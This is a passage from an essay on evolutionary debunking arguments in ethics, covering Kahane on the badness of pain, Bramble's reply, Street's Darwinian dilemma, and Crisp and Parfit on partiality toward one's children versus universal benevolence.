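### The badness of pain

Kahane nonetheless grants, for the sake of argument, that selection explains partiality but not universal benevolence. He still thinks the debunking argument defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To conclude that the donor should pay for malaria prevention, one must also believe something like "suffering is bad."

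Natural selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality. A creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits a mother's belief that her son should come first, it also discredits her belief that a fever is bad for him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could keep universal benevolence, but without beliefs about what is bad for people, it would give them no reason to prevent malaria.

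Evolution might not discredit some views about what makes a life good, because selection is unlikely to have favored them. Kahane's examples are ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who trusted only such views would have to promote contemplation and ignore pain, which nobody in this debate wants.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw the problem and answered that if every theory of wellbeing has a debunking explanation, this gives nobody a reason to prefer one theory to another, so we can go back to comparing the theories as we did before. Kahane uses the cult to show why this answer fails. If two members disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that the cult brainwashed them both, they can't simply go back to their disagreement.

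Defenders of impartial concern have better replies, but partialists can use them too. One is that people can see by reflection that pain is bad, whatever selection did to make them believe it. Many parents would say the same about what they owe their children. Another is to start from the conviction that pain is bad and infer that selection, by making people avoid injury, happened to lead them to a true belief. A partialist can draw the same kind of inference from the conviction that parents owe their children special care. Kahane concludes that utilitarians who use debunking arguments risk "a kind of epistemic suicide."

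Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by questioning whether selection explains the belief that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain will avoid injury, so it gains little by also having the belief. The obvious response is that the belief comes from the hatred and the hatred comes from selection, but Bramble suggests that the hatred may have come first. Perhaps even very simple creatures could tell that pain was bad before injuries hurt. Animals whose injuries happened to be painful then avoided them more carefully, and selection spread the connection between injury and pain.

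It is at least as likely that the hatred of pain and pain's connection with injury evolved together. Bramble replies that we could then have evolved to hate any feeling, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred. People do want many things not to happen without finding them awful in the way that pain is awful. But selection could also explain why pain is awful, since an animal that only mildly preferred not to be bitten might not run fast enough. And a parent can say that a child seems to deserve love, so this defense of the badness of pain again helps the partialist.

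### Street's Darwinian dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to Sharon Street's more sweeping argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against value realism, the view that some things are good, bad or required independently of anyone's attitudes. The donor is a realist if they think a child's death in Borno would be bad even if nobody minded it.

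People in very different cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. Street thinks these judgments would be different if humans had evolved differently. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill other males' cubs, their considered moral views would probably allow this. If they had evolved like social insects, they might care about their own survival only as far as it helped the community.

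The realist has to explain how selection is related to the truth about value, and Street thinks there are two options, both bad:

- There is no relation. Then selection has affected people's values as wind and tides affect a boat bound for Bermuda. It could have carried them to the truth, but only by extraordinary luck, so most of their value judgments are probably mistaken.
- Selection favored ancestors who could recognize the truth about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one does better. Parents who judged that they should feed their children fed them, and the children survived. The judgment had this effect whether or not it was true, much as a reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove works without being true of anything.

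A realist may reply that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on the values they inherited. Street answers that people can only test some value judgments against others, and that all of them started from attitudes shaped by selection. Singer's "escalator of reason" has the same problem if everyone starts reasoning with evolved values.

Step 4 of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument is meant to avoid this. Understanding stars didn't help our ancestors have more children, yet people can do astrophysics. Perhaps knowledge of moral truths is a similar byproduct of intelligence. Street had considered this idea and objected that astrophysics extends more basic abilities to understand one's surroundings, which were useful because they were accurate. The realist has to say which useful ability extends to truths about value. If that ability had nothing to do with value, it would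 be as lucky for it to detect such truths as for an eye to arise as a side effect of something unrelated to sight.

According to Crisp, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think the useful ability is reason in general. If universal benevolence is a necessary truth, like those of mathematics, we should expect rational beings to converge on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that people may believe they should help distant strangers partly because they grasp that pointless suffering is bad. This is possible, and Street's argument does not rule out that some moral truths are truths of reason. But the comparison with mathematics would be more convincing if careful moral thinkers agreed as much as mathematicians do.

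Street rejects realism rather than conclude that nothing matters, because she finds it far-fetched that people are wrong about nearly everything they value. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes, and things came to have value because living creatures valued them. In her view, even pain is bad only because the creatures who feel it mind it. Some patients on certain drugs report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and Street thinks it is then no longer bad for them.

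On this view, the donor and a parent who puts family first can have equally good reasons, since each acts on what they value. Kahane thinks strict impartiality is very hard to defend if value comes from human attitudes, because so many of those attitudes are partial. The fitness version of the objection is no stronger, since its defenders claim that people ought to spread their genes whether or not they care about doing so.

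### What parents can say

A mother who hears these arguments may wonder why her love for her son should need support from evolutionary theory. She puts him first because of their relationship, not their genes. A debunker can answer that selection explains why the relationship seems to her a reason to put him first. Sidgwick thought it was "certainly not" self-evident that people owe more to their own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on them. Crisp finds Sidgwick's claim remarkable and suspects that the great majority of rational people would reject it.

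De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that feeling strongly about special duties to one's children isn't enough to justify them, but they don't rule out other justifications. An impartial justification might be that children do best when particular adults are responsible for them. This would support feeding one's own children before other people's, but probably not buying them a second vacation while a stranger's child goes without a bed net. Crisp agrees that strong feeling isn't enough, and adds that this is just as true of universal benevolence.

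Parfit also thought that partial reasons survive. In one of his cases, you can save either yourself or a stranger after a shipwreck, and the stranger would live somewhat longer. Parfit held that you have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that, viewed impartially, the stranger has more at stake than you do. They suspect that readers agree with Parfit because those readers are thinking about what would move them, not what they have reason to do. Yet they call their debunking argument "persuasive but not decisive." Its strength matters a great deal because the main evidence against it is a set of intuitions that they have tried to debunk.

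Crisp has lately moved toward their position for a different reason. If two actions differ only in that one produces more happiness, Crisp thinks no reasonable person would deny that this counts in its favor. If they differ only in whether you or another innocent person does better, Crisp is less sure that you have any reason to favor yourself. If we visited one planet whose inhabitants threw away happiness for nothing and another whose inhabitants gave no special weight to themselves, we would doubt the rationality of the first group more. Egoism also depends on a self that lasts through time, and Crisp has come to find the Buddhist denial of such a self more plausible.

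Crisp's principle supports the donor without condemning the mother, because it holds only when other things are equal. The mother's relationship with her son could still outweigh the larger benefit to a stranger. Crisp also recommends suspending judgment on the whole question, because philosophers who are equally good at thinking about it disagree.

### Beliefs and desires

Debunking arguments take away a person's grounds for a belief. On Hume's view a desire has no such grounds, because it doesn't represent anything as true. A mother who learns that she loves her son because selection favored loving mothers hasn't discovered a mistake, and she will probably go on loving him. The same is true of a donor who learns that pity for strangers began as pity for neighbors. So people who think that rationality concerns only means can disregard the debunking arguments on both sides, but they can't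 use them either. For example, they can't use de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument to call the neighbor irrational.

Street does count desires among the attitudes that selection shaped. On her account, the pull to feed one's young is much older than the judgment that one ought to, and selection influenced moral judgments mainly through such feelings, some of which chimpanzees seem to share. But the dilemma arises only for someone who thinks these attitudes should match an independent truth. A person who holds the Humean view of reasons doesn't think so, and can accept Street's account of where human values came from without changing their own.

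Evolutionary explanations can more easily undermine desires that depend on beliefs. Suppose the donor gives only because they believe it is an objective truth that a stranger's life matters as much as their own. If Street persuades them that there are no such truths, they may stop giving, or they may find that they still can't bear the thought of children dying for lack of a bed net. Similarly, a man who plans to leave his money to cousins he has never met, because he believes people have duties to their blood relatives, might learn why people tend to believe this and decide he would rather leave it to a friend.
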